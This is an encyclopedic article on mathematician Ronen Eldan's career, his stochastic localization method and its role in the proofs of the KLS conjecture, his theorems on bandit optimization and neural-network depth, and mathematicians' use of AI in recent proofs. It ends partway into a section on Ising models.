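# Ronen Eldan: from probability theory to language-model research

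## Training, academic posts, honors and the move to industry

Ronen Eldan (born 1980) is an Israeli mathematician who first worked on the geometry and probability of high-dimensional spaces and then turned to language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. He took his doctorate at Tel Aviv University, joined the faculty of the Weizmann Institute of Science, and later moved to Microsoft Research and then to OpenAI. Mathematicians know him best for stochastic localization, a random process he invented around the time of his doctorate. It became a central tool for work on the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture, a 1995 claim about the smallest surface that can cut a high-dimensional solid in two. Language-model researchers are more likely to know him for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories that can teach very small models to write coherent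 English.

Eldan's career matters to readers interested in language models partly because he came to the field as a theorist. His published work contains theorems, experiments on trained models and case reports of mathematicians using AI, and these deserve different degrees of trust. His career also matters because mathematicians have since used AI in the field he left. In October 2026 Pierre Bizeul, Boaz Klartag (one of Eldan's two doctoral advisers) and Lehec (2026) proved the conjecture in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits conjecture*. The 32-page paper includes a paragraph on how they used AI. Later that month Hughes (2026) wrote in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, on Microsoft Research's blog, that the proof removed a major obstacle to understanding how efficient randomized algorithms are.

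### The Open University and Tel Aviv

In *A Breakthrough in High-Dimensional Geometry*, a profile by Uni (2022) for the New York Academy of Sciences, Eldan said that he liked physics and engineering and enjoyed building things as a child. While still a soldier, he signed up for mathematics and physics courses at the Open University of Israel, where he later finished a mathematics degree. He chose mathematics partly because the university had no physics labs.

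He went on to Tel Aviv University. Uni lists a master's degree and a doctorate there, while the profile in Blavatnik Awards' *Ronen Eldan* lists a second bachelor's degree from Tel Aviv and no master's. Each may omit a degree that the other includes. The sources agree on the doctorate. According to the Simons Foundation, he received it in 2013 under Klartag and Vitali Milman, both specialists in the geometry of high-dimensional shapes.

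His doctoral research was on the "Distribution of Mass in Convex Bodies". A convex body is a solid shape that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Balls and cubes are convex, but a doughnut is not, because a segment between two of its points can cross the hole.

"Mass" here means volume, which is distributed in surprising ways when the number of dimensions, n, is large. Shrinking a convex body by one percent toward a point inside it multiplies its volume by 0.99 to the power n. In three dimensions, the smaller copy keeps about 97 percent of the original volume. In 500 dimensions, it keeps less than one percent, so almost all the volume lies in the thin outer layer that the shrinking removed. Intuition from ordinary space is a poor guide to such bodies, and much of the field is about working out how they behave instead.

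The wider field is high-dimensional probability, the study of random objects described by very many numbers. In the conversation with Uni, Eldan gives the example of a health insurer that has 50 blood measurements for each member. Each member is then a point in a 50-dimensional space, and the members with diabetes form some region of that space. The shape of the region affects whether a machine-learning algorithm can find it from examples.

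The number of possible combinations is the obvious difficulty. Even if each of the 50 tests had only two outcomes, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations, far more than any insurer has members. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. But large numbers of variables also produce regularity. The share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin typically misses one half by about five percentage points, and in 10,000 tosses by about half a point. The field looks for similar regularities in much more complicated objects, whose parts depend on one another.

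### How he works

As a pure mathematician, Eldan worked without a laboratory or elaborate software. "Most of the time it's me with myself, and I just think," he told Uni, adding that he does this on trains and while waiting in line. Asked whether he could force ideas to come, he joked that a room with bare concrete walls, no windows and no internet would help his mathematics most. He called work with students perhaps the most fulfilling part of academic life and credited his mentors, but he thought most ideas come to a person sitting alone.

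Eldan recalls that the idea for stochastic localization came to him at a street corner in central Tel Aviv, as he was cycling back from the university and on his way to buy falafel. He thought of checking whether a method from the mathematics of Brownian motion, the random movement of diffusing particles, might help with his problem, although the two seemed unrelated. He says it was not a eureka moment, and that he saw the idea might lead to a breakthrough only when he worked on it that evening and over the following days. He gave this account about nine years later, so its details deserve some caution, but it matches his general view that a large part of mathematical research is finding insights in an unrelated theory and weaving them into one's own. The journal *Geometric and Functional Analysis* published the resulting paper in 2013, the year of his doctorate.

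### Postdoctoral years and the Weizmann Institute

After Tel Aviv, Eldan went to the Seattle area, where he spent a couple of years as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond and at the University of Washington, according to the Simons Foundation's biography. The Blavatnik Awards biography also lists a postdoctoral post at the Weizmann Institute, while Uni mentions only Microsoft. Some reference entries list the University of Washington under his education, but this is probably a mistake, since the two fuller biographies describe his time there as a postdoctoral post and list no degree from the university.

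In 2015 he returned to Israel to join the faculty of the Weizmann Institute, a research university in Rehovot, where he was an associate professor by 2022. According to the Simons Foundation, he began in probability theory, functional analysis and convex geometry and later expanded toward theoretical computer science, learning theory (the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from examples) and optimization. He taught a course on geometry and data science and studied what neural networks can and cannot express. *Ronen Eldan's home page* lists neural networks and computational complexity among his interests.

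Eldan spent a sabbatical in 2021–22 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was a von Neumann Fellow in the School of Mathematics, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Both his own page and the Institute's entry, *Ronen Eldan*, list him there. Uni instead lists the sabbatical at Princeton University, which is a separate institution.

### Honors

The Israel Mathematical Union gave Eldan its Haim Nessyahu Prize in 2013 and its Erdős Prize in 2018. Blavatnik Awards lists both prizes without giving reasons for them. The Nessyahu Prize is for doctoral theses, so it presumably recognized his work at Tel Aviv. The Erdős Prize honors mathematicians working in Israel, with a preference for younger ones, and is harder to connect to a single result.

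In 2021 he was invited to speak at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main gathering, held every four years. Such an invitation is itself an honor and does not normally come with a citation. His paper for the proceedings surveys what he calls one of his main long-term projects, which uses stochastic calculus to study high-dimensional objects by following a random process through time. Stochastic localization is the best-known product of that project.

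In February 2022, Eldan won the Blavatnik Award for Young Scientists in Israel in physical sciences and engineering, with $100,000 in unrestricted funds, for "groundbreaking contributions to high dimensional probability". The award's sponsors credited him with solving long-standing conjectures and developing methods that statisticians and computer scientists use, above all in the theory of machine learning. Uni calls him the first pure mathematician to win the Israeli award, which dates from 2017, while Blavatnik Awards lists him under applied mathematics. Both labels are defensible, since his theorems about abstract shapes proved useful for analyzing algorithms.

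Later that year he won a 2023 New Horizons in Mathematics Prize, which the Breakthrough Prize Foundation gives to early-career mathematicians. The number theorists James Maynard and Ana Caraiani won it in the same round, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *IAS Scholars Win 2023 Breakthrough Prize Foundation Awards*. The citation in Breakthrough Prize's *Ronen Eldan* credits him with creating stochastic localization, and credits the method with "significant progress" on open problems that include KLS and Bourgain's slicing problem, a related question about how large the flat slices of a convex body must be. Both problems were still open in 2022, so the citation was accurate, but Uni had written that February that the method had led to the solution of the slicing problem.

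### Microsoft Research and OpenAI

Eldan returned to Microsoft Research in 2022, this time to study language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* (2023). In February 2022 he was still on sabbatical from Weizmann. The New Horizons Prize, which the Weizmann Institute's *Prof. Ronen Eldan* page announced on 2 November 2022, lists him at both Weizmann and Microsoft Research. He probably started between those dates and seems to have held both affiliations for a time.

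A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network consists of layers of simple computing units, and its parameters are the strengths of the connections between them. The parameters start out as random numbers, so the untrained network produces gibberish. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters so that the predictions match the text more closely.

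A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Quanta Magazine puts GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, at nearly 200 billion, while the models Eldan trained for TinyStories had between one million and about 30 million. A list of a million parameters can be treated as a point in a million-dimensional space, and training moves that point. Eldan wrote on his Microsoft Research staff page that his main goal was to use his knowledge of high dimensions to uncover the principles behind the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

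In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li*, Eldan described himself as "kind of new to LLMs or deep learning in general" and as coming from pure math. Taken literally, this understates his experience, since he had already published theorems about what neural networks could in principle compute, but he was new to training them and studying what they do. The change of workplace was smaller than the change of method, because he already knew Microsoft Research from his postdoctoral years and had written papers with its staff since at least 2015.

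The most important of those colleagues was Sébastien Bubeck, who works on machine learning and optimization. Bubeck was an assistant professor at Princeton University for three years before joining Microsoft Research in 2014, according to *Sébastien Bubeck*, a biography published by GESDA, a Geneva science-policy foundation. He and Eldan wrote several papers together on decision-making algorithms. Bubeck came to lead the Machine Learning Foundations group in Redmond, where Eldan was a principal researcher, and later became a Microsoft vice president overseeing small language models. Fortune reported on 14 October 2024 that he was leaving for OpenAI. Microsoft said he would work there toward artificial general intelligence, but the companies did not disclose his role, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI* (2024), published the next day.

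Yuanzhi Li worked with Eldan on the first language-model experiments. He also came from theory, and said in the 2023 interview that he had worked on the theory of machine learning for seven or eight years. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) lists Microsoft Research as the affiliation for both men, and Quanta Magazine reports that Li was also at Carnegie Mellon University.

Eldan's departure from Microsoft is harder to date than his arrival. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024), which presented a Microsoft language model with 14 billion parameters, lists Eldan, Li and Bubeck at Microsoft Research. Bubeck's departure had been public for two months by then, so the list is good evidence that all three worked on the model at Microsoft, but weak evidence that Microsoft still employed them in December. It is also the latest evidence of Li's affiliation in this record,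 and his next employer remains unclear.

Reporters at the technology news site The Information named Eldan among "20 Rising Stars at OpenAI and Its Rivals", in an article that the site's *Talent Tracker* dates to 10 March 2025. They chose the researchers after talking to employees and managers who had worked with them or competed against them, looking for people who had contributed a great deal to their firms but rarely appeared in the news. The headline covers several companies, so it does not by itself establish that Eldan had already moved.

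Firm evidence that Eldan had joined OpenAI came eight months later. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), published on 20 November 2025, collects cases in which scientists had used the company's model in their research, and it lists Eldan as an author affiliated with OpenAI. He most likely joined at some point in the year before publication. The paper also lists Bubeck and Yin Tat Lee at OpenAI. Both had written a paper on decision-making algorithms with Eldan while he was still at Weizmann.

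## Stochastic localization and the KLS conjecture

Eldan became known for a paper about cutting high-dimensional solids, which he wrote in 2012 while still a doctoral student. Some shapes can be divided in half by a disproportionately small cut. The usual example is a dumbbell, with two heavy balls joined by a thin bar. A small cut through the bar divides it in half, and the bar also slows heat or a random walker moving between the balls. A dumbbell is not convex, and a flat cut that halves a convex body cannot be disproportionately small, but a curved one might be. The KLS conjecture amounts to the claim that convex bodies contain no hidden dumbbells, as Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021) puts it.

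### Three conjectures in order of strength

Mathematicians usually state the conjecture for probability distributions. A distribution is log-concave if its density has the form $e^{-V}$ for a convex function $V$. Examples include the uniform distribution on a convex body, where $V$ is constant inside the body and infinite outside, and Gaussians, where $V$ is quadratic. A distribution is isotropic if its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, which means it has variance one in every direction. This condition excludes trivial cases such as a long needle, where a cut across the middle has small area only because the needle is long.

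The Poincaré constant, $C_P$, detects bottlenecks. It is the smallest $C$ for which every reasonably smooth function $f$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) \le C\,\mathbb{E}|\nabla f|^2.$$

On the dumbbell, let $f$ be −1 on one ball and 1 on the other, changing only along the bar. Its variance is close to 1, but its gradient is nonzero only in the bar, which holds almost none of the mass, so $C_P$ must be very large. For an isotropic distribution, $C_P$ is always at least 1, because the function $f(x) = x_1$ has variance 1 and a gradient of length 1. The KLS conjecture is that a single constant bounds $C_P$ from above for all isotropic log-concave distributions in all dimensions. Up to constant factors, this is equivalent to the original claim that a flat cut has the smallest boundary measure relative to the mass of the smaller side.

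The thin-shell conjecture is weaker than KLS. An isotropic random vector $X$ in $n$ dimensions has an average squared length of $n$, so its length should be near $\sqrt n$. The conjecture is that the typical difference between the two stays below a constant that does not depend on $n$. For example, a standard Gaussian vector in 10,000 dimensions has a length of about 100, with a typical error below 1. The conjecture follows from KLS by applying the Poincaré inequality to $f(x) = |x|^2$, whose gradient is $2x$. This gives $\operatorname{Var}(|X|^2) \le 4nC_P$, and therefore $\mathbb{E}(|X|-\sqrt n)^2 \le 4C_P$.

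Bourgain's slicing problem, from the 1980s, is weaker still. The problem is to determine whether every convex body of volume one has a flat slice whose area exceeds some fixed constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. Eldan told Quanta Magazine that his first reaction was "how hard can it be?", but that the problem looked more delicate the more he thought about it. He and Klartag proved that the thin-shell conjecture implies a positive answer. In his 2012 paper, Eldan proved that the thin-shell conjecture also implies the stronger KLS conjecture, up to logarithmic factors.

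### Building the process

In one dimension, the process starts with a density $f$ whose mean, or barycentre, is $a$. Each step multiplies the density by either $1+\varepsilon(x-a)$ or $1-\varepsilon(x-a)$, with equal probability, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Both factors equal 1 at the barycentre, and the total probability stays 1 because the average of $x-a$ is zero. The next step uses the new density and its barycentre. In $n$ dimensions the factor is still linear and equal to 1 at the barycentre, but it slopes in a random direction.

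Smaller and more frequent steps lead to the continuous process that Eldan (2012), in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog via a Stochastic Localization Scheme*, constructed. At time $t$ the density is $f_t = F_t f$, where $F_0 = 1$ and

$$\frac{dF_t(x)}{F_t(x)}=(x-a_t)^{\top}A_t^{-1/2}\,dW_t.$$

Here $a_t$ and $A_t$ are the barycentre and the covariance matrix of $f_t$, and $dW_t$ is a tiny step of Brownian motion, which replaces the coin toss. The matrix $A_t^{-1/2}$ scales each step inversely to the current spread, so the slope is steeper in directions where the distribution has already become narrow.

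The process changes the density, but averaging $f_t$ over all possible random histories gives back $f$. This is because the two coin-toss factors average to 1 and, in the continuous version, $dW_t$ has mean zero, so the expected change in $F_t(x)$ is zero at every point. The probability of any set under $f$ is therefore the average of its probabilities under $f_t$.

A Gaussian factor also builds up. Heads followed by tails multiplies the density by roughly

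$$(1+\varepsilon(x-a))(1-\varepsilon(x-a)) = 1-\varepsilon^2(x-a)^2 \approx e^{-\varepsilon^2(x-a)^2}.$$

The linear terms of opposite tosses cancel, but the quadratic terms always have the same sign, so they accumulate. After many steps, $F_t$ is the exponential of a random linear function times $\exp(-\tfrac12\langle B_t x,x\rangle)$, where the matrix $B_t$ grows at the rate $A_t^{-1}$. Over time, the second factor concentrates the distribution toward a single random point, which is why the process is called localization.

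*Perspectives on Stochastic Localization* (Shi, Tian and Zhang, 2025) collects several other ways to construct a simpler, later version of the process, without the matrix $A_t^{-1/2}$. In one of them, someone draws a hidden point from $f$, and an observer sees increasingly precise measurements of it. The density $f_t$ describes what the observer should believe about the point at time $t$. It narrows as measurements arrive, but its average over all possible measurements is still $f$. After a change of time variable, the process also matches the diffusion models that generate images.

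For the standard Gaussian on a line, the process has an exact solution. The process adds $-B_t x^2/2$ to the original exponent $-x^2/2$, so the remaining variance $A_t$ satisfies $1/A_t = 1+B_t$. Since $B_t$ grows at the rate $1/A_t$, $B_t = e^t-1$ and $A_t = e^{-t}$. The barycentre moves by $e^{-t/2}\,dW_t$, so its variance at time $t$ is $1-e^{-t}$. The remaining variance and the variance of the barycentre always add up to 1, the variance of the original Gaussian, and each is one half at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

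### From thin shells to cuts

Take a set $E$ that holds half of the mass of $f$. To show that $E$ has a large boundary, it is enough to show that widening it by some distance $r$ always adds a fixed share of the mass. A smaller distance gives a stronger result. If a log-concave density contains a Gaussian factor of width $r$, widening by a constant multiple of $r$ is enough in every dimension. Eldan's plan was to run the process until the Gaussian factor is strong, bound the new mass under $f_t$, and average to get the same bound for $f$.

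The process has to stop early because $f_t$ eventually shrinks to a point inside or outside $E$, so $E$ no longer divides the mass. Eldan showed that the mean squared difference between the share of mass in $E$ and one half is at most $t$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at any time before 0.08 the share is between 0.1 and 0.9 with probability above one half.

The Gaussian factor must therefore become strong in a short time. It grows at the rate $A_t^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it grows slowly in any direction in which $f_t$ has become wide. This is not a problem on average, because the expected value of $A_t$ is $e^{-t}$ times the identity for every isotropic starting distribution, just as for the Gaussian. But a single run can stretch the distribution in some direction, and in high dimensions there are many directions in which this could happen.

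Most of the technical work in the paper goes into ruling this out. With probability at least $1-n^{-10}$, no direction stretches by more than a constant factor before time $1/(K_n^2\log n)$. The number $K_n$ is the largest possible size of certain third moments, which measure how lopsided an isotropic log-concave distribution can be. By that time the Gaussian factor has a width of about $K_n\sqrt{\log n}$, and Eldan could bound $K_n$ using thin-shell estimates. The resulting theorem is

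$$G_n^2\le C\,\log n\left(\sigma_1^2+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{2}+\dots+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{n}\right).$$

In this formula, $\sigma_k^2$ is the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}(|X|-\sqrt k)^2$ over isotropic log-concave vectors in $k$ dimensions. The reciprocal $1/G_n$ is the smallest possible ratio of a set's boundary to its mass, over all isotropic log-concave distributions in $n$ dimensions and all sets with at most half the mass. A large $G_n$ means that, for some distribution, one of these sets has a small boundary relative to its mass. The KLS conjecture is that $G_n$ stays bounded as $n$ grows.

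If the $\sigma_k$ are bounded, the sum grows like $\log n$ and the theorem gives $G_n \le C\log n$. In 2012 the best thin-shell bound, by Olivier Guédon and Emanuel Milman, was $\sigma_n \le Cn^{1/3}$, which gave $G_n \le Cn^{1/3}\sqrt{\log n}$. The previous record, $n^{5/12}$, combined the same thin-shell bound with an earlier theorem of Sergey Bobkov. Eldan wrote that his result "slightly improves" the record, which is fair because, ignoring the unknown constants, the new bound is smaller only when $n$ exceeds about 24 million. The reduction and the process itself mattered more than the new bound. Any later progress on thin shells would now carry over to KLS, and other mathematicians soon improved the process.

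### The bounds up to July 2026

Some papers on KLS bound $G_n$, which later authors call $\psi_n$, and others bound the Poincaré constant $C_P$. The largest $C_P$ in dimension $n$ is comparable to $G_n^2$, so squaring a bound on $G_n$ converts it to a bound on $C_P$. Eldan's result then becomes $n^{2/3}\log n$.

Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala then refined the process and used it to lower the bound to $\sqrt n$. They had first announced a nearly constant bound, but Klartag found a gap in the proof within days. For several years the $\sqrt n$ bound looked like a natural limit, and Eldan remembered thinking, "Yeah, maybe this is the truth." The result implied nothing new about slicing, where mathematicians already had several proofs of the corresponding bound.

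Yuansi Chen, a statistician then doing a postdoc in Zurich, found a way around the gap in late 2020. His argument uses one bound on the KLS constant to derive a better one, and repeating this step gives a bound that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$. The full conjecture was still open, but Eldan told Quanta Magazine that nobody in his community knew Chen, and that it was "pretty cool" to see someone "coming out of nowhere" solve one of its most important problems. Eldan also said that people outside geometry should care because random walks are almost the only effective way to sample random points, and many algorithms depend on such samples.

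Klartag and Joseph Lehec reduced the bound to a power of $\log n$ in 2022, and Arun Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala lowered the exponent later that year. In 2023 Klartag reduced the bound to $\log n$ by combining stochastic localization with a sharper inequality relating the curvature of a log-concave density to its Poincaré constant.

The two weaker conjectures were proved before KLS. Uni's claim in February 2022 that stochastic localization had settled the slicing problem was premature. The best result at the time, Chen's, still allowed the largest slice to shrink very slowly as the dimension grows. Klartag and Lehec solved the problem fully in 2024, building on a bound by Qingyang Guan. Their proof used stochastic localization along with other tools, so Uni was right about the method's importance. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec,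 2026) cites a simpler recent proof by Brazitikos that does not use stochastic localization.

Klartag and Lehec also proved the thin-shell conjecture, with a construction related to stochastic localization. Chen and Klartag then found a different proof, based on a differential equation called the Monge–Ampère equation. Their proof gives the bound $\operatorname{Var}(|X|^2)\le 8n$. The constant 8 is the best possible, because equality holds when the coordinates of $X$ are independent exponential variables shifted to have mean zero.

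Letwin's *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$* (July 2026) extended this last argument from $|x|^2$ to all quadratic functions, proving the Poincaré inequality for them with $C = 2$ in every dimension. It follows that $K_n$, the third-moment quantity from Eldan's 2012 paper, is at most $2\sqrt2$. Combined with Klartag's 2023 inequality, this lowers the bound on $C_P$ to $\sqrt{\log n}$. Letwin disclosed that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro had pointed him to a special case of his key estimate, which he then generalized, and that it wrote all the regularity arguments in the appendix.

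| Year | Result | $C_P$ is at most a constant times |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | $n$ |
| 2011 | Guédon and Milman, with Bobkov's theorem | $n^{5/6}$ |
| 2012 | Eldan | $n^{2/3}\log n$ |
| 2016 | Lee and Vempala | $n^{1/2}$ |
| 2020 | Chen | $n^{o(1)}$, less than any fixed power |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | $(\log n)^{10}$ |
| 2022 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala | $(\log n)^{6.45}$ |
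| 2023 | Klartag | $\log n$ |
| 2026 | Letwin | $(\log n)^{1/2}$ |

### The proofs of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang posted a bound of $16^{\log^* n}$, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm to bring $n$ down to 1 or less. It is 3 for a million and 4 for $10^{80}$, so the bound was constant for practical purposes but still depended on $n$. Three days later they replaced the paper with a 140-page version, *An $O(1)$ Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026), which removes the dependence on $n$ and proves the conjecture. Microsoft Research announced this proof in the blog post credited above to Hughes, which carries Zhang's byline.

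Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec finished the proof in a different way, starting from a criterion in Song and Zhang's first version. The criterion uses exponential tilts, which multiply the density by $e^{\langle z,x\rangle}$ and rescale it to total mass 1. The average of a function $f$ under the tilted density is a function of the vector $z$. If the Taylor coefficients of this average at $z=0$ grow at most like $R^d$ with their order $d$, relative to the size of $f$, then $C_P \le CR^2$. The remaining step was to find an $R$ that does not depend on the dimension.

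Their proof uses stochastic localization in one place, to control cumulants, which are quantities built from the moments of a distribution. The second cumulant is the covariance, and the third is the third-moment tensor that Letwin had bounded. The three mathematicians extend his bound to all orders by induction. Under Eldan's process, the random change in the cumulant of order $m$ involves the cumulant of order $m+1$. They add up the squared size of the order-$m$ cumulant, measured against the current covariance, over the whole run. Bounding this total also bounds the order-$m$ cumulant at the start and the total for order $m+1$, so the induction can continue.

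For this step, Bizeul and colleagues used Eldan's original process instead of Lee and Vempala's version, partly because the average covariance is then simply $e^{-t}$ times the identity. The rest of the proof does not use the process. A technique called suspension adds a coordinate built from many independent copies of $f$, and this turns the cumulant bounds into the tilt bounds that the criterion requires.

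In the acknowledgements, the three mathematicians write that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in the paper, with the notable exception of suspension, which was their own idea. They describe their role as mostly understanding the proofs and improving the exposition. The paper opens with the remark that, given the progress of recent decades, the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools". Their account is strong evidence, since Klartag and Lehec had worked on the problem for years and had no obvious reason to play down their own part. But it covers only this paper, and the proof depends on the criterion and the third-moment bound, which came from earlier work.

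A third proof, which appeared the same month, uses no random processes. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, also start from Letwin's inequality, but they control higher orders by looking for the worst possible pair of distribution and test function and showing that even this pair satisfies the bound. They too relied on AI, but the work was divided more evenly. They proposed searching for a worst pair and building up the higher orders through recursive estimates. AI proposed basing the recursion on the Appell polynomials, a classical family, and several AI models helped work out the main estimates. The proof gives an explicit bound, $C_P \le 25$. The exponential distribution on a line has a Poincaré constant of 4, so the best universal constant lies between 4 and 25.

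## Theorems about algorithms and neural networks

Eldan published his first theorems about machine learning in 2015, eight years before TinyStories. In 2013 he had proved a theorem in a related area, noise stability, which also has uses in computer science and game theory. Take two standard Gaussian vectors with correlation ρ, so that one is a noisy copy of the other. The noise stability of a set is the probability that both vectors land in it. For a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that holds half the mass, this probability is 1/3 when ρ = 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent vectors. Christer Borell proved in 1985 that no set of the same mass is more stable than a half-space. Elchanan Mossel and Joe Neeman showed in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) that any set that is almost as stable must resemble a half-space. Eldan's *A two-sided estimate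 for the Gaussian noise stability deficit* (2013) nearly determined how much stability a set loses by differing from a half-space. If a set differs from the corresponding half-space on a small share δ of the mass, its stability is lower by at least a constant times $\delta^2/|\log\delta|$. The constant does not depend on the dimension, and the exponent 2 is the best possible. The proof tracks the probability that a Brownian motion will end in the set as the motion proceeds.

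### Learning from one number per round

With Sébastien Bubeck, Eldan worked on bandit convex optimization, a game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ a learner picks a point $x_t$ in an $n$-dimensional convex body $K$, for example the settings of $n$ dials. An adversary picks a convex loss function $\ell_t$ with values between 0 and 1. The learner then finds out only $\ell_t(x_t)$, the loss at the chosen point, and nothing about the slope or about other points. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he played. The learner's regret is

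$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{x\in K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x),$$

the total loss minus the loss of the best single point in hindsight.

For a decade, the best general algorithms had regret that grew like $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, while the best lower bound was $\sqrt T$. Ignoring dimension factors, these rates give an average excess loss per round of 0.1 and 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. Bubeck and Eldan (2015) proved in *Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization* that $\sqrt T$ is the optimal rate in every dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound on the expected regret in dimension $n$ is $c\,n^{11}\log^4(T)\sqrt T$, for an adversary who fixes all the losses in advance.

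The learner has to explore without incurring too much loss. Suppose the learner believes that the loss is $f$, whose minimum is zero, but the true loss $g$ falls below $-\varepsilon$ somewhere. If $g$ could be any function, the dip might be so narrow that a single measurement would almost certainly miss it, especially in high dimensions. But if $g$ is convex, lowering it at one point also changes it over a wide region. Bubeck and Eldan constructed a distribution of test points, spread over many distance scales, that detects this change with a probability that shrinks only polynomially with the dimension. Their strategy mixes the apparently best point with a test point, so that the learner gains information about the true best point whenever it risks a large loss. The total regret is bounded because the amount of such information is limited.

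This proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not give a practical one. It relies on a minimax theorem, which lets the learner assume a known probability distribution over the adversary's choices. Approximating the resulting strategy directly could take time exponential in a power of $T$.

*Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lee, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ with only a polynomial dimension factor. The algorithm uses each observed loss to form an unbiased estimate of a blurred version of the loss function, in which each value is a weighted average of the original ones. A single observation is not enough for an unbiased estimate of the whole original function. The algorithm maintains a probability distribution that shifts toward points with low estimated loss, and it plays points from a blurred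 version of that distribution. Convexity makes it possible to choose a blur for which low regret on the blurred losses implies low regret on the real ones. The estimates are reliable only in a region around the current distribution. If the best point may have left this region, the algorithm restarts, which is safe because its regret is negative then.

The new bound was $c\,n^{9.5}\log^{7.5}(T)\sqrt T$. Regret can't exceed $T$, so even ignoring the constant and the logarithms, the bound is informative only after about $n^{19}$ rounds, or $10^{19}$ rounds in ten dimensions. For any realistic game, the older $T^{3/4}$ algorithms had a better guarantee because their dimension factor is much smaller. The three researchers conjectured that the optimal regret is about $n^{1.5}\sqrt T$, but thought it "quite plausible" that $n\sqrt T$, the known rate for linear losses, was attainable.

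Two papers from 2026 nearly determine the best possible regret. *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, by Rajaraman and Han, ruled out $n\sqrt T$ by proving a lower bound of $n^{4/3}\sqrt T$. In November, *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*, by Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, achieved the conjectured rate of $n^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors (in the title, $d$ is the dimension and $n$ the number of rounds). Its algorithm also uses a trusted region and restarts. The remaining gap is a factor of $n^{1/6}$, or about 2.2 in 100 dimensions, so a better algorithm may still exist.

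### Why a third layer can matter

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, which they presented at a conference in 2016, asked whether a neural network can make up for missing layers with more neurons. A two-layer network of width $w$ computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{w}v_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i).$$

Each of the $w$ neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, such as $\max\{z,0\}$. A three-layer network passes the results through a second set of neurons before the final sum. A two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if its width $w$ is large enough, so the question is how large $w$ has to be.

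For every sufficiently large dimension $d$, Eldan and Shamir constructed a function $g$, with values between −2 and 2, and a probability distribution for its inputs. A three-layer network whose width is a constant times $d^{19/4}$ computes $g$. Every two-layer network $f$ of width at most $ce^{cd}$ has an error of

$$\mathbb{E}(f(x)-g(x))^2\ge c,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $d$.

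The function $g$ is nearly radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can therefore approximate it easily. The first set of neurons approximates the squares of the coordinates, which add up to the squared distance, and the second approximates $g$ from that sum.

To show that two layers are not enough, Eldan and Shamir used the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves with different directions and frequencies. The output of each neuron in a two-layer network varies along only one direction, $w_i$, so its waves all lie on one line through the origin, and those of $k$ neurons lie on $k$ lines. They chose the input distribution so that weighting the network by it thickens each line into a tube. Far from the origin, $k$ tubes cover at most about $ke^{-d}$ of all directions, while the transform of a radial function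 is spread evenly over all of them. If the radial function also has a substantial high-frequency part, the tubes miss almost all of that part unless $k$ is exponential in $d$. Eldan and Shamir constructed such a function by dividing space into thin spherical shells and giving each shell a positive or negative sign. They proved that random signs work on average, so at least one choice of signs must work.

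The lower bound holds for weights of any size and almost any activation function $\sigma$. But the theorem is about which functions a network can represent with some setting of its weights, and training might never reach the setting that computes $g$. The theorem therefore does not imply that a three-layer network would learn $g$, or that it would learn anything else better than a two-layer one. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) addresses the separate question of whether training finds efficient deep solutions. Eldan and Shamir also built $g$ specifically for the proof. They conjectured that many other radial functions are equally hard for two layers, but did not prove it.

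### Fast sampling from Ising models

The Ising model began as a model of magnets. It is a probability distribution on $n$ spins, each of which is +1 or −1:

$$p(x)\propto\exp\left(\tfrac12\langle x,Jx\rangle+\langle h,x\rangle\right).$$

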